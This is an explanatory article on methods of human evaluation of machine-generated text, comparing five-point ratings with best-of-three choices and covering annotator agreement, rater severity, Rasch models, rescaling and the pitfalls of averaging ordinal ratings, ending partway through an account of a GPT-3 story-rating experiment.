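# Five-point ratings and best-of-three comparisons in human evaluation of generated text

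## What do five-point ratings and best-of-three choices ask of an annotator?

In human evaluation of generated text, people judge what a computer program has written. Researchers use it to compare programs, called systems, that summarise, translate, hold conversations or tell stories. The judges, called annotators, may be paid workers, subject experts or volunteers. An annotator can score each text separately, commonly from 1 to 5, or read several texts written for the same prompt and pick the best. Picking the better of two texts is called a pairwise comparison, and picking the best of three is a best-of-three choice. Annotators can use either format to judge one property, such as fluency, or to give a single verdict on overall quality.

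Human evaluation is slow and costly, and automatic metrics offer a way around it. The two best known, BLEU and ROUGE, count the word sequences that a system's text shares with a human-written reference. Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022), in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, explain why this works poorly for open-ended writing. A story prompt or a long article allows far more good texts than any set of references can cover, so similarity to a reference is weaker evidence of quality when the task leaves more freedom. Language models' texts are also now sometimes better than the human reference, as Reiter points out in *NLG Evaluation* (2026), a short history of evaluation in natural language generation (NLG). When they are, closeness to the reference does not indicate quality.

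The main alternative to human annotation is now a language model acting as judge. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, traced this change through 3,334 papers from 2020 to 2025. Model judges appeared in under 1% of papers before 2023 and in 46% in 2025, while the share with human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%. Model judges match people moderately well on overall quality, but on fluency and coherence the typical correlation was about 0.4 or lower. Only 16% of the 2025 papers reported checking a model judge against people. Human judgments are also the standard for testing automatic ones. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, warn that errors in a weak human evaluation carry over into whatever researchers calibrate against it.

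### One article, three summaries

Suppose three systems have each summarised the same news article about a city's decision to close a bridge. Summary A is accurate and clear. Summary B is equally accurate but clumsy. Summary C reads well but gives the wrong closing date. An annotator first sees the article with one summary at a time and answers "How good is this summary?" on a scale from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good). Later she sees the same three summaries side by side and picks the best.

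| | Three five-point ratings | One best-of-three choice |
|---|---|---|
| Her record | A: 4, B: 4, C: 3 | A |
| Number of possible records | 125 | 3 |
| How good each summary is | Yes, by her own standard | Missing |
| A against B | Tie | A is better |
| A against C | A is one level higher | A is better |
| B against C | B is one level higher | Missing |

The annotator may well have preferred A to B while she was rating, but she considered both a 4, and the scale can't record the difference. Choosing the best of three records that preference but loses nearly everything else. We can't tell from her choice whether the three summaries were excellent or bad, or whether A was better by a wide or narrow margin. We also can't tell whether she preferred the clumsy summary to the one with the wrong date.

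To rate consistently, an annotator has to apply her own standard in the same way across perhaps hundreds of texts, including each cut point (the quality at which, say, a 3 becomes a 4). Choosing the best of three doesn't require such a standard, but she has to keep all three texts in mind and pick one even when one is more accurate and another has better style. She also gives only one answer after reading three texts, whereas rating them would have produced three.

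A five-point rating is an absolute judgment because the annotator measures the text against her own standard, whereas a choice is relative because she compares the texts with each other. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding*, a 2026 survey of story generation, describes typical cases of both. Chhun and colleagues had crowd workers rate 1,056 stories on five-point scales for six criteria, including coherence, empathy and surprise. Ran and colleagues had evaluators compare pairs of stories, and their system, BookWorld, won 75.36% of the comparisons. That win rate depends on how strong the rival systems were.

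Absolute judgments often have a relative element. *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk* (2021) recounts experiments in which crowd workers, unlike English teachers, failed to tell generated stories from human ones. The workers' judgments improved when they saw a human text alongside the generated one, which gave them something to calibrate their ratings against. Some current studies include a comparison by design. For *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), three annotators rated 100 texts from 1 to 5, but they saw the texts in pairs, in random order, so they had the competing text in view as they rated. The researchers collected outright preferences in a separate study of 30 pairs and analysed them separately.

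An annotator who is given no definition of a criterion has to supply one, whether rating a text on a five-point scale or choosing the best of three. Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020), in *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, examined 165 NLG papers and found that just over half defined none of the criteria they evaluated. The papers used "fluency" for 15 different notions or combinations of notions.

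### Thurstone, Likert and the single question

Both methods go back to the psychology of the 1920s and 1930s. Louis Leon Thurstone set out a theory of comparison in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). He assumed that an object makes a somewhat different impression each time someone judges it, so when two objects are nearly equal, sometimes one seems greater and sometimes the other. The share of judgments in favour of each then indicates the distance between them. If 55 of 100 annotators prefer A to B and 90 prefer A to C, B is close to A and C is far below it, although no annotator stated a distance. Later formulas for turning choices into scores, such as the Bradley–Terry model, use the same idea.

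Rensis Likert introduced his scale in *A Technique for the Measurement of Attitudes* (1932). It consists of several statements about one attitude. The respondent rates each statement from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and the researcher adds up the answers. *A Simple and Reliable Method of Scoring the Thurstone Attitude Scales*, a follow-up from 1934, applied this scoring to Thurstone's questionnaires. The answer most favourable to the attitude scored 5 and the opposite answer scored 1, so "strongly agree" could score either, depending on how the statement was worded.

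Most NLG papers that mention a Likert scale use the term loosely for a single question with five levels. *The use of rating and Likert scales in Natural Language Generation* (Amidei, Piwek and Willis, 2019) reviewed 135 papers from ten years of specialist conferences. Of the 37 that used Likert scales, only one combined the items into a total. The single question is more exactly called a Likert-type item or a five-point rating.

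To measure the clarity of summary A with a true Likert scale, a researcher might ask annotators to rate their agreement with four statements on a five-point scale. These could include "I understood every sentence at first reading" and, scored in reverse, "The order of the sentences confused me". The total can take 17 values, from 4 to 20, and a mistake on one statement changes it only a little. The researcher can also test whether the four answers are consistent with one another. A single question has five possible values and allows no such test, which is one of the objections that van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues raise in *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text* (2019). They recommend either several seven-point items per criterion or a ranking task.

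Five-point ratings are ordinal data, meaning that their levels have an order. In interval data, such as temperatures in degrees Celsius, equal differences between the numbers also represent equal differences in the thing measured. This isn't guaranteed for ratings, since the step from "poor" to "fair" may be larger than the step from "good" to "very good", and the size of a step may vary between annotators. Taking a mean assumes that the steps are equal, while a median requires only that the levels have an order. Amidei and colleagues counted 68 papers that treated their ratings as interval data, three of which justified doing so. A best-of-three choice is a label with no levels to average, so the natural summary is the share of choices that each system wins.

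### Error and agreement

Ratings and choices both contain error. Noise is error without a consistent direction, so it averages out over enough judgments. An annotator who is tired or misreads a sentence might give summary A a 3 that would have been a 4 the day before. Bias consistently pushes judgments one way, and collecting more of the same sort does not remove it. An annotator who rates everything one level too low turns ratings of 4, 4 and 3 into 3, 3 and 2, but still picks A. A preference for long texts, however, can distort both ratings and choices.

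Reliability is how far repeated or independent judgments give the same result. Validity is how well the judgments track the quality researchers want to measure. Noise lowers reliability, but a bias that all annotators share can raise it. If all the annotators pick the longest summary without checking the closing date, they agree perfectly but may still have chosen the summary with the error.

Researchers usually estimate reliability from the agreement between annotators. The raw percentage flatters them, because two people who guess will sometimes give the same answer. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With *p*ₒ for the observed agreement and *p*ₑ for the agreement that chance would produce,

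κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Suppose two annotators agree on 60% of items and use all options equally often. If they choose between two summaries, guessing would produce 50% agreement, and kappa is (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.2. If they choose among three, guessing would produce 33%, and kappa is 0.4. On a five-point scale the same 60% gives 0.5. Even these corrected values are hard to compare across formats, since plain kappa counts a 4 against a 5 as just as much of a disagreement as a 1 against a 5.

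Real annotators seldom use the options equally. When Mei and colleagues tested their own team's coding of research papers, 81% agreement on yes/no questions gave a kappa of 0.51, and 69% agreement on multiple-choice questions gave 0.52. If the yes/no answers had been evenly split, 81% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.62. A lopsided mix of answers makes chance agreement more likely, so kappa subtracts more for it. In extreme cases kappa falls below zero. If two annotators each flag 5 of 100 summaries as containing an error, and never flag the same one, they agree on 90% of the summaries. The agreement expected by chance is 90.5%, so kappa is about −0.05.

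Several other measures appear in the literature:

- Krippendorff's alpha compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement that chance would produce, works for any number of annotators, and can treat near misses on a scale as smaller disagreements.
- Kendall's W measures how closely several annotators' rankings of the same texts coincide, from 0 (no common order) to 1 (identical rankings).
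- Split-half reliability is the correlation between the scores from two random halves of the judgments.

Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, report an alpha of 0.585 alongside a raw agreement of 79.2%. For one category with hardly any positive cases, their alpha was negative, which they attribute to the scarcity of cases rather than real disagreement. Such gaps are a good reason to publish the raw percentage next to the corrected figure, as van der Lee and colleagues advise. Van der Lee and colleagues also caution that low agreement may come from genuine differences between readers, which a better procedure would not remove. Only 12.5% of the human evaluations in their 2018 sample came with an agreement figure, mostly between 0.3 and 0.5. In Mei and colleagues' sample from 2024 and 2025, 46% did.

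### How common each method is

Reiter counted 25 papers at the main NLG conference in 1990, none of which included a structured quantitative test. By 2010 rating scales and rankings were both standard techniques, and most researchers who ran human evaluations used one or the other. Ratings were more common. Howcroft and colleagues reviewed 165 papers from 2000 to 2019, which contained 478 evaluations of single criteria. Annotators scored texts directly in 207 of these (43%) and judged texts relative to each other in 72 (15%). The gap was narrower in van der Lee and colleagues' survey of 89 papers from 2018, which found 14 uses of five-point scales and 10 of preference judgments.

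Mei and colleagues' count is more recent and covers only longer texts. Among 284 papers from 2024 and 2025, 26% used yes/no judgments, 22% pairwise comparison, 22% Likert scales, 21% other numeric scales and 3% ranking tasks, with some papers using more than one. Pairwise comparison is now as common as the Likert format, although all types of rating combined are probably still more common. None of these surveys lists best-of-three choice separately, but the small share of ranking tasks suggests it is rare.

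Reiter sees a different shift, in which more researchers ask knowledgeable people to mark specific problems in a text. Texts from language models are nearly always fluent, and their remaining faults are more often wrong facts, omissions or a poor fit to the context. Rating scales seem to work less well for these faults, especially with crowd workers, some of whom use a language model to do the task. In summary C, a knowledgeable annotator would mark the closing date.

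## How do vaguely defined rating levels let in annotator bias?

Many rating scales label each level with a word without defining it. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had graduate students score a chatbot's answers from 0 to 5. The instructions labelled scores up to 1.0 "Poor", scores from 3.1 to 4.0 "Good" and anything higher "Excellent", and listed four things to consider, including helpfulness and depth. Because the labels weren't defined, each student had to decide how helpful a "Good" answer has to be.

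To rate a text on a five-point scale, an annotator forms an impression of its quality, compares that impression with the four cut points she uses to separate the levels, and reports the level it falls in. A label such as "good" names a level without defining where it begins, so two careful annotators can begin it at different places.

Suppose we could measure quality exactly, from 0 to 10, and annotators perceived it without error. Annotator A moves up a level at 2, 4, 6 and 8. Annotator B is stricter and moves up at 3, 5, 7 and 9. Text X has a quality of 6.5 and goes to B, who gives it a 3 because it lies between 5 and 7. Text Y has a quality of 6.2 and goes to A, who gives it a 4 because it lies between 6 and 8. The worse text is therefore rated one level higher, even though both annotators were consistent. Both would choose X if they saw the texts side by side, because that choice doesn't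 depend on where either annotator divides the levels.

If the quality of the texts is spread evenly between 0 and 10, A and B disagree on 40% of them, and A's rating is one level higher each time they disagree. Over many texts, A's ratings average 3.0 and B's average 2.6.

Researchers who study examiners have a standard formula for such differences, the many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre published in 1989. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) sets it out for people's test answers. Applied to texts, it reads

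log(*P*ₖ / *P*ₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − λ − τₖ

where *P*ₖ is the probability that the annotator gives level *k*, θ is the quality of the text, δ is the difficulty of scoring well on the criterion, λ is the annotator's severity and τₖ is the threshold for level *k*. The cut points are less sharp here than in the example. A text exactly on an annotator's cut point for a 4 is as likely to get a 4 as a 3. If it lies one unit lower, and she is deciding between those two levels, the chance of a 4 drops to 27%. Severity raises all of an annotator's cut points by the same amount, which is the only difference between A and B.

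Real annotators also space their cut points differently. In *VetScore*, Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026) fitted a version of the model with separate cut points for each annotator. Veterinary students and practitioners had rated 4,068 claims from AI-generated answers by how much harm each could do if it were wrong, from 1 (no clinical consequence) to 5 (direct patient harm). Three people rated each claim, and Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.467. The cut points differed substantially between annotators but were in the right order for all but one. Kartáč and colleagues conclude that the experts used the scale differently, not inconsistently. Because the annotators were similar in overall severity, comparing their average ratings would have missed much of these differences.

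### Common response tendencies

The table shows how five imaginary annotators would rate the same four texts.

| Annotator | Cut points | Quality 1.5 | Quality 3.5 | Quality 6.5 | Quality 8.5 | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, evenly spaced | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3.0 |
| B, severe | 3, 5, 7, 9 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Lenient | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Avoids the end levels | 1, 4, 6, 9 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3.0 |
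| Overuses the end levels | 4, 4.5, 5.5, 6 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3.0 |

Severity and leniency are the simplest tendencies. Han, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Baby Bear*, give the example of one shopper who gives five stars to any product that is "not bad" and another who gives five stars only to products that exceed expectations.

An annotator who avoids 1 and 5 may be saving the 5 in case a better text comes along. She rates excellent texts too low and terrible ones too high, so her average looks normal. The veterinary experts mostly used levels 2 to 4.

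Sharma, Vats and colleagues (2026), in *IntelliAsk*, found the opposite pattern when they rated questions about research papers, some written by peer reviewers and some by language models. They judged whether each question took real thought to answer, cited evidence from the paper, and engaged with the paper's actual content. They began with a 1–5 scale. A quarter of the way through, over 85% of the ratings were a 1 or a 5, and the final study used yes/no judgments. They annotated the questions themselves, so they presumably understood the criteria. Perhaps most of the questions really were of two kinds, since a question either cites something specific in the paper or doesn't. We can't tell from the ratings alone whether such a pattern comes from the annotators or from the texts.

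For the annotator in the last row, level 1 covers four points of quality and level 2 covers only half a point, but averaging the ratings treats the steps between levels as equal.

Ratings can also cluster at the top of the scale, because the annotators are lenient or because the texts are good. Annotator A gives a 5 both to a text of quality 8.2 and to one of 9.6, while the more severe annotator B gives them a 4 and a 5, so a severe annotator is more useful for comparing good texts. Fluent writing may add to the clustering by getting high ratings for accuracy that it hasn't earned. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites psychological research in which people were more likely to believe statements that were easy to take in. Better cut points would not prevent this error, because it arises in the annotator's first impression. Nine of the 19 medical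 papers that Elangovan and colleagues sampled used Likert scales to judge factual correctness and completeness.

Cut points can also move while an annotator works, since she may expect more of a text after reading several excellent ones. If A's cut points rise by half a point, text Y falls from a 4 to a 3. The usual rating models leave this out because, as *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out, they treat severity as independent of the order in which an annotator works. Severity can also drift over longer periods.

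Some inconsistency favors neither higher nor lower ratings. Elangovan and colleagues cite a study of recommender systems in which 65% of users changed a rating when they rated the same item again a short time later. Extreme ratings tend to be more stable than middling ones. The cut-point model could explain this, since a 3 has a cut point on either side and a 5 has only one.

### When different standards favour a system

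Whether a severe annotator distorts a comparison of systems depends on which systems' texts she rates. Suppose systems P and Q write equally good texts, again with qualities spread evenly from 0 to 10. If A and B each rate half of each system's texts, P and Q both average 2.8. If the researchers assign texts at random, A, the more lenient annotator, may rate slightly more of one system's texts by chance, but the effect of this noise shrinks as the number of texts grows.

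If A rates 80% of P's texts and 20% of Q's, and B rates the rest, P averages 2.92 and Q 2.68. Collecting ten times as many ratings in the same proportions would leave the gap at 0.24 and make it look more certain. Such an uneven split could easily happen if a team evaluated P in March and added Q in June with a different group of workers.

Unequal shares of the texts also matter for the other tendencies. An annotator who avoids the end levels rates strong systems too low and weak ones too high, so she hides part of the difference between two such systems if she rates most of the texts from either one. Order effects are noise if the order is random. But if the annotator always reads P just before Q, Q's ratings may be too low or too high every time, which is why Elangovan and colleagues recommend shuffling.

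Bias can remain even with equal shares. If every annotator has A's cut points and two systems write texts of quality 8.2 and 9.6, both systems score 5 because A's cut point for a 5 is low. This favors the weaker system, even though the annotators treat both systems the same way.

### Fewer levels, wider ranges and sliders

With fewer levels, annotators have fewer boundaries between levels to disagree about. In *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) had crowd workers judge short summaries of news articles. They found that ratings of the same summary varied more between workers with five levels than with three, and they used three levels. They report this result in one sentence, without numbers. If they compared raw variances, some of the increase came from the wider scale. A scale from 1 to 5 covers twice the range of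 a scale from 1 to 3, so the same relative disagreement produces four times the variance.

Workers still disagreed a lot when using three levels. For overall quality, the variance between workers judging the same summary was 0.28, the same as the variance between summaries. For fluency, the variance between workers was 0.32, larger than the 0.26 between summaries.

A large hate speech dataset also used scales with more levels than annotators could use. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) describes how 11,143 people rated social media comments on ten questions, nine of which had five levels. When researchers fitted a Rasch model to the ratings, some levels did not work as successive steps, and merging levels improved the fit. Only two of the nine questions kept all five levels, and four were reduced to two levels. However, the comments were written by people rather than generated,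 and some questions asked about topics such as calls for genocide, where five degrees may be hard to imagine.

Fewer levels improve agreement more than they reduce bias. Suppose A and B now only pass or fail each text, A with a cut point at 5 and B at 6. They disagree on 10% of texts instead of 40%, but the gap between their average ratings is still one tenth of the scale. A passes 50% of texts and B 40%, while on the five-point scale their averages differed by 0.4 out of a possible 4. The gap hasn't shrunk because each disagreement, though less frequent, is now as large as the scale allows. Pass/fail ratings also lose the difference between X and Y, since both pass.

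Li and colleagues tested whether the range of a rating scale affects reliability. Twelve graduate students rated the same 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100, about a week or more apart. They could use fractions on every scale, so the study doesn't test whether the number of levels matters. The reliability of the twelve students' average rating was 0.957, 0.941 and 0.953 respectively, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This measure counts a student's consistent severity as error. People seem to rate about equally reliably with all three ranges.

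Averaging twelve students' ratings hides much of the disagreement between them. The usual conversion gives a single student a reliability of about 0.65, 0.57 and 0.63 on the three rating ranges. The items also came from six quite different tasks, including judging toxicity and whether two sentences mean the same thing. For the 25 summaries, the panel's reliability rose slightly as the range widened, from 0.930 to 0.943 and 0.963. For the 25 chatbot answers, it fell from 0.899 to 0.895 and 0.862. With so few items, neither trend is a good reason to prefer one range. The study's main finding was that model judges agreed best with people on the 0–5 scale.

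A slider has no levels, so an annotator no longer has to round a text she considers 6.5 out of 10 to a 3 or a 4 on a five-point scale. But she still needs a standard for where to place the slider. If annotator B rates every text 10 points lower out of 100 than annotator A does, B might give text X a 55 while A gives text Y a 62. Y then gets the higher score, although both annotators would rate X above Y.

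Han and colleagues compared a slider, a scale with seven labelled levels, and a blank line on which annotators clicked. Ten crowd workers judged how positive or negative each of 100 product reviews was. The reliability of a single judgment was 0.74 for both the slider and the labelled levels, and 0.64 for the blank line. The slider was the quickest, but its starting position can influence the answer, a problem the blank line avoids. Gehrmann and colleagues report that Belz and Kow (2011) also found similar results from continuous and discrete scales in language evaluation, although annotators preferred the continuous ones. Sliders therefore seem to improve convenience and precision more than they reduce bias.

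### Descriptions, examples and training

Vague rating levels need descriptions, which are harder to write than they seem. Elangovan and colleagues repeat an example from Pradhan and colleagues, in which annotators asked "Is there a dog in this image?" might reasonably wonder whether a toy dog, a wolf or half a dog counts. Pradhan and colleagues suggest having workers first look for ambiguous cases, so that the researchers can label a few and add them to the instructions before the real annotation begins.

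Some evidence from model judges suggests that describing the levels helps. When Kartáč and colleagues removed the detailed description of the harm scale from the instructions to two models, one model's correlation with the experts fell from 0.73 to 0.67 and the other's from 0.72 to 0.67. The experts' thresholds still differed, though, even with guidelines that the researchers had refined in a pilot.

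Example texts can define a rating level more clearly than a description, because annotators can look for the example most like the new text. *Z-Reward* (2026) applied this idea to generated images, with 15 to 20 examples for every level of every criterion. Annotators then compared images that had the same prompt and rating, and raised or lowered the ratings by half a point when they could tell the images apart. The examples evidently didn't capture some differences that annotators could see only side by side. Including so many examples also made the guide very long, with at least 300 images for four criteria with five levels each. Elangovan and colleagues warn that annotators can't remember an overly detailed guide, and so work more slowly and agree less.

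Training has similar limits. The variances of 0.28 and 0.32 come from workers who had completed Chaganty and colleagues' ten-question tutorial and saw reminders of what each level meant on the rating buttons. Training can also wear off, so *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends monitoring severity over time. In Chaganty and colleagues' study, requiring workers to correct the summaries they found fault with helped more than training, and significantly reduced annotator variance in the ratings themselves. Counting the corrections worked better still. The variance between workers, as a proportion of the variance between summaries, was 0.36 for corrections and 1.00 for ratings of overall quality. With corrections, the price per summary rose from about $0.15 to $0.40.

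### Balancing and rescaling

Researchers can accept that annotators differ and make sure that every annotator rates every system equally often. A would have given both X and Y a 4, and B would have given both a 3, so the two texts would tie instead of the worse one winning. Over many texts the better system should come out ahead, because a cut point will separate some of the pairs. In *ELQA* (2022), a study of answers to questions about English, each annotator saw five answers to a question together, three from systems and two from people, and rated them from 1 to 5. A generous annotator and a strict one can then still agree on which system is best. This design requires more reading from each annotator, makes the ratings partly comparative, and leaves the low ceiling in place.

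The researchers then rescaled the ratings as *z*-scores, subtracting an annotator's mean from each of her ratings and dividing the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely her ratings spread. For the four texts in the table above, the severe and the lenient annotator both end up with −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3, so the difference in severity disappears. The annotator who avoids the end levels and the one who overuses them also end up with identical scores of −1, −1, 1 and 1. But both had given the texts of quality 6.5 and 8.5 the same rating, and rescaling can't recover the difference between those texts.

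*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), on translation, describes rescaling scores with *z*-scores or with a simpler method that multiplies each annotator's scores so that everyone has the same mean. Both methods are fair only if the annotators rated equally good texts on average. If annotator A rated only system P and annotator B rated only system Q, both systems would have the same mean after rescaling, however much better P was.

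*Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) found that some annotators had very high or very low mean ratings, possibly because they had received unusually good or bad images. When the researchers adjusted each rating for the image's average rating, fewer annotators looked extreme, though a few still did. This adjustment requires several ratings per image.

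A Rasch model estimates the quality of the texts and the severity of the annotators together. It too needs annotators whose assignments overlap, because otherwise it can't separate a strict annotator from a weak set of texts. Kartáč and colleagues used a Rasch model to convert the ratings to a common scale, with thresholds averaged over all the annotators. This method can correct for stable differences in how annotators space their cut points, which *z*-scores do only roughly, but an annotator whose standards shift halfway through remains a problem.

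### Do definitions remove the bias or move it?

Suppose the guide for the three bridge summaries reserves levels 4 and 5 for texts without factual errors. Summary B, which is accurate but clumsy, can get a 4, and summary C, which has the wrong closing date, gets a 3 at most. If another guide reserves levels 4 and 5 for texts that a reader understands at first reading, C can get a 4 and B gets a 3 at most. Annotators following either guide could agree almost perfectly with one another, but the two guides would favour different systems.

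Chaganty and colleagues make the same point about their own improvements. When researchers change what they ask annotators, they also change the quality they are measuring. Annotators can share a bias, so high agreement doesn't show that the new question is the right one, or even that its rating levels work. When Sachdeva and Boudol had nine language models answer the hate speech questions, the models agreed well on the violence question, with an alpha of 0.758, even though their thresholds for it were out of order.

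Well-defined levels can remove much of the bias that comes from each annotator's own cut points between levels, so a text's rating depends less on who reads it. Whoever writes the rating guide still has to decide how many clumsy sentences are as bad as one wrong date. That decision affects every rating in the same direction, and hiring more annotators will not average it out. But if the researchers publish the guide, readers can see the decision and disagree with it, which they can't do with cut points that annotators never wrote down.

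## What goes wrong when five-point ratings are averaged?

A mean treats the steps between levels as equal, even when their descriptions suggest otherwise. In *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (2025), two people rated 300 machine-written text continuations on a scale where 2 ("fair") meant significant problems, 3 ("good") meant that the text got its message across, and 4 ("very good") meant that it was also clear and had few errors.

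Suppose annotators give system X's two texts a 2 and a 5, and both of system Y's texts a 3. X has the higher average, 3.5 to 3. But suppose the five levels stand for qualities of 1, 2, 4, 4.5 and 5. The ratings and the order of the levels are unchanged, but Y now has the higher average, 4 to 3.5.

The reason is easier to see if we split the difference between the two means into steps:

mean of X − mean of Y = sum over levels *k* of (size of the step up to *k*) × (share of X's texts rated *k* or higher − share of Y's)

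Half of X's texts are rated 2 and half are rated 5, while all of Y's are rated 3. X's texts are therefore better on average only if the difference in quality between levels 3 and 5 is larger than the difference between levels 2 and 3.

### When the spacing of the levels matters

One system stochastically dominates another if, for every level of the scale, at least as large a share of its texts is rated at that level or higher. Its mean then can't be lower than the other's, however the levels are spaced. Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, illustrate this with invented data on how often 100 Marines and 100 college students feel sad, from "never" to "always". In one version the students' ratings dominate the Marines'. In the other the students average 3.62 and the Marines 2.75, but 30% of the Marines are always sad and only 20% of the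 students are. If the step from "often" to "always" is large enough, the Marines are sadder on average. Tests that use ranks instead of means don't solve this problem, because they also reduce each group to its central tendency. Schnuerch and colleagues recommend checking for dominance first. For generated text, the comparisons most at risk are those between an erratic system and a consistent one, such as X and Y.

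In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) measured how unevenly people space the levels of a rating scale. They asked people in Britain and the United States to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, then to arrange the levels along a line to show the spacing they had in mind. They scored each arrangement from 0 (equal steps) to 1 (the whole range in a single step). The average was 0.174 among the 883 people who passed the checks, so most people's spacing was only mildly uneven.

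On the same measure, the recoding that put Y ahead scores 0.35, about twice the average. But a recoding that scores only 0.174 can erase X's lead. If the levels stand for 1, 2.1, 3.55, 4.3 and 5, both systems average 3.55. An ordinary amount of unevenness can therefore cancel a lead of half a level, though only if the large step falls between particular levels. The survey also used numbered levels, and annotators may space labels such as "fair" and "good" less evenly.

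Kaiser and Lepinteur reanalysed 73 economics papers on wellbeing. About 25% of the results changed direction under some plausible spacing of the rating levels, and about 60% did under some spacing that kept the levels in order. Results with strong statistical support were much less sensitive to spacing. About 95% of those originally significant at the 0.1% level stayed significant at the 5% level whatever the spacing. The relative sizes of effects were more sensitive to spacing than their directions. A claim that one change to a system improved its texts twice as much as another therefore needs more support than a claim that both changes helped.

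### What a mean rating has to assume

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, use utility theory from economics to set out what must be true for a mean rating to show which system annotators prefer. Their argument has five premises:

1. Every text has a utility for an annotator, meaning how good she thinks it is.
2. A system is a lottery over texts, because it produces each possible text with some probability.
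3. A rating estimates the utility of one text, so the mean rating estimates the system's expected utility, the average over everything it might write.
4. The annotator prefers whichever system has the higher expected utility.
5. Different annotators' utilities are on a common scale, so that a researcher can average them.

Uneven steps break the third premise. The fourth holds only if the annotator's preferences satisfy the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. She must be able to compare any two systems (completeness), and if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, she must prefer X to Z (transitivity). If she ranks Y between X and Z, some mixture of X and Z must be as good to her as Y (continuity). Mixing a third system into both X and Y in equal proportions must not change which of the two she prefers (independence).

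Ethayarajh and Jurafsky think independence often fails. Suppose a company prefers X to Y, and neither system ever swears. If a small share of texts from an offensive system Z is mixed in with each system's texts, the company may be unable to use either mixture and so become indifferent between them. The example is convincing for a company choosing what to release. But a researcher who reports a mean may only want to describe the average quality of the stories, without claiming that anyone would choose the system. She doesn't need the fourth premise, but she still needs the third and, if she has several annotators, the fifth. Comparisons of single texts don't avoid the problem, since a system can have a high win rate despite rare but severe failures.

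### How rounding can reverse a result

Even if the steps between levels are equal, a five-point rating discards the differences within a level. For example, if an annotator judges utility on a continuous scale from 0 to 5 and rounds up to get her rating, texts she judges at 3.1 and 3.9 both get a 4.

| System | Utilities | Mean utility | Ratings | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3.9 and 1.9 | 2.9 | 4 and 2 | 3.0 |
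| Y | 3.1 and 2.1 | 2.6 | 4 and 3 | 3.5 |

X is better by 0.3, but Y gets the higher mean rating. Rounding up adds only 0.1 to the score of each of X's texts and 0.9 to each of Y's, so Y gains 0.8 on X, more than X's true lead. Rounding up adds less than one level, so it can't reverse a true difference of a full level or more. But as Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out, new systems are often only slightly better than the ones before them.

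Their proof shows that such reversals are possible, but they are probably uncommon in large samples, because X's texts would have to keep falling just below a cut point and Y's just above one. If the utilities of a system's texts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of only half a level, rounding up adds between 0.497 and 0.503 of a level on average, wherever the curve is centred. Two such systems therefore gain almost the same amount, except near the ends of the scale, where texts pile up in the top or bottom level. Kaiser and Lepinteur also found that discrete and continuous measures of life satisfaction gave almost identical regression results.

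Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend continuous scales where averaging is appropriate at all. These scales fix a real but usually small error. They don't guarantee equal steps, since an annotator may treat the distance from 80 to 90 as larger than that from 40 to 50, and they don't make different annotators' scores comparable.

### Why annotators' ratings don't simply add up

When every rater scores every item, constant differences in severity between raters cancel out. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), for example, four raters scored all of the teams' creative proposals, and their average scores ranged from 3.05 to 5.36.

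Differences in range don't cancel, as three imaginary annotators show.

| Annotator | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 1 |
| Second | 3 | 4 |
| Third | 3 | 4 |
| Mean | 3.67 | 3.00 |

Two of the three prefer Y, but X has the higher mean. The first annotator may see an enormous difference, in which case X may deserve to win, or she may use the whole scale for a difference that the others would call one level. We can't tell which from the ratings. Converting them to *z*-scores would put Y ahead, but only by treating all three preferences as equally strong.

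Ethayarajh and Jurafsky take a sufficient condition for averaging ratings from the computer scientist Craig Boutilier: all annotators agree on the best and worst possible texts and give them the same two values. Translation researchers can come close to this by showing every annotator a correct and an incorrect translation to mark the ends of the scale. Stories have no agreed best text, so reference stories wouldn't meet the condition, though they could still make annotators' ranges more alike.

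### The experiment with GPT-3 stories

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky propose asking annotators about the systems directly, a method they call system-level probabilistic assessment. An annotator reads several texts from each of two systems and estimates, from 0 to 100, the chance that the first system writes better. The researcher averages these estimates and tests whether the average differs from 50%. Each annotator decides how much one terrible story should count against four good ones, so the researcher doesn't have to choose a rule for weighing them.

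Ethayarajh and Jurafsky tested comparison by probability alongside five-point ratings with 90 crowd workers. Each worker read five stories by each of five anonymous writers, who were a human and four versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 model (Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci, from smallest to largest). The workers first compared the writers by probability and then rated one story by each. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky expected each model to beat the next smaller one, the human to beat Ada, and the human and Davinci to tie.

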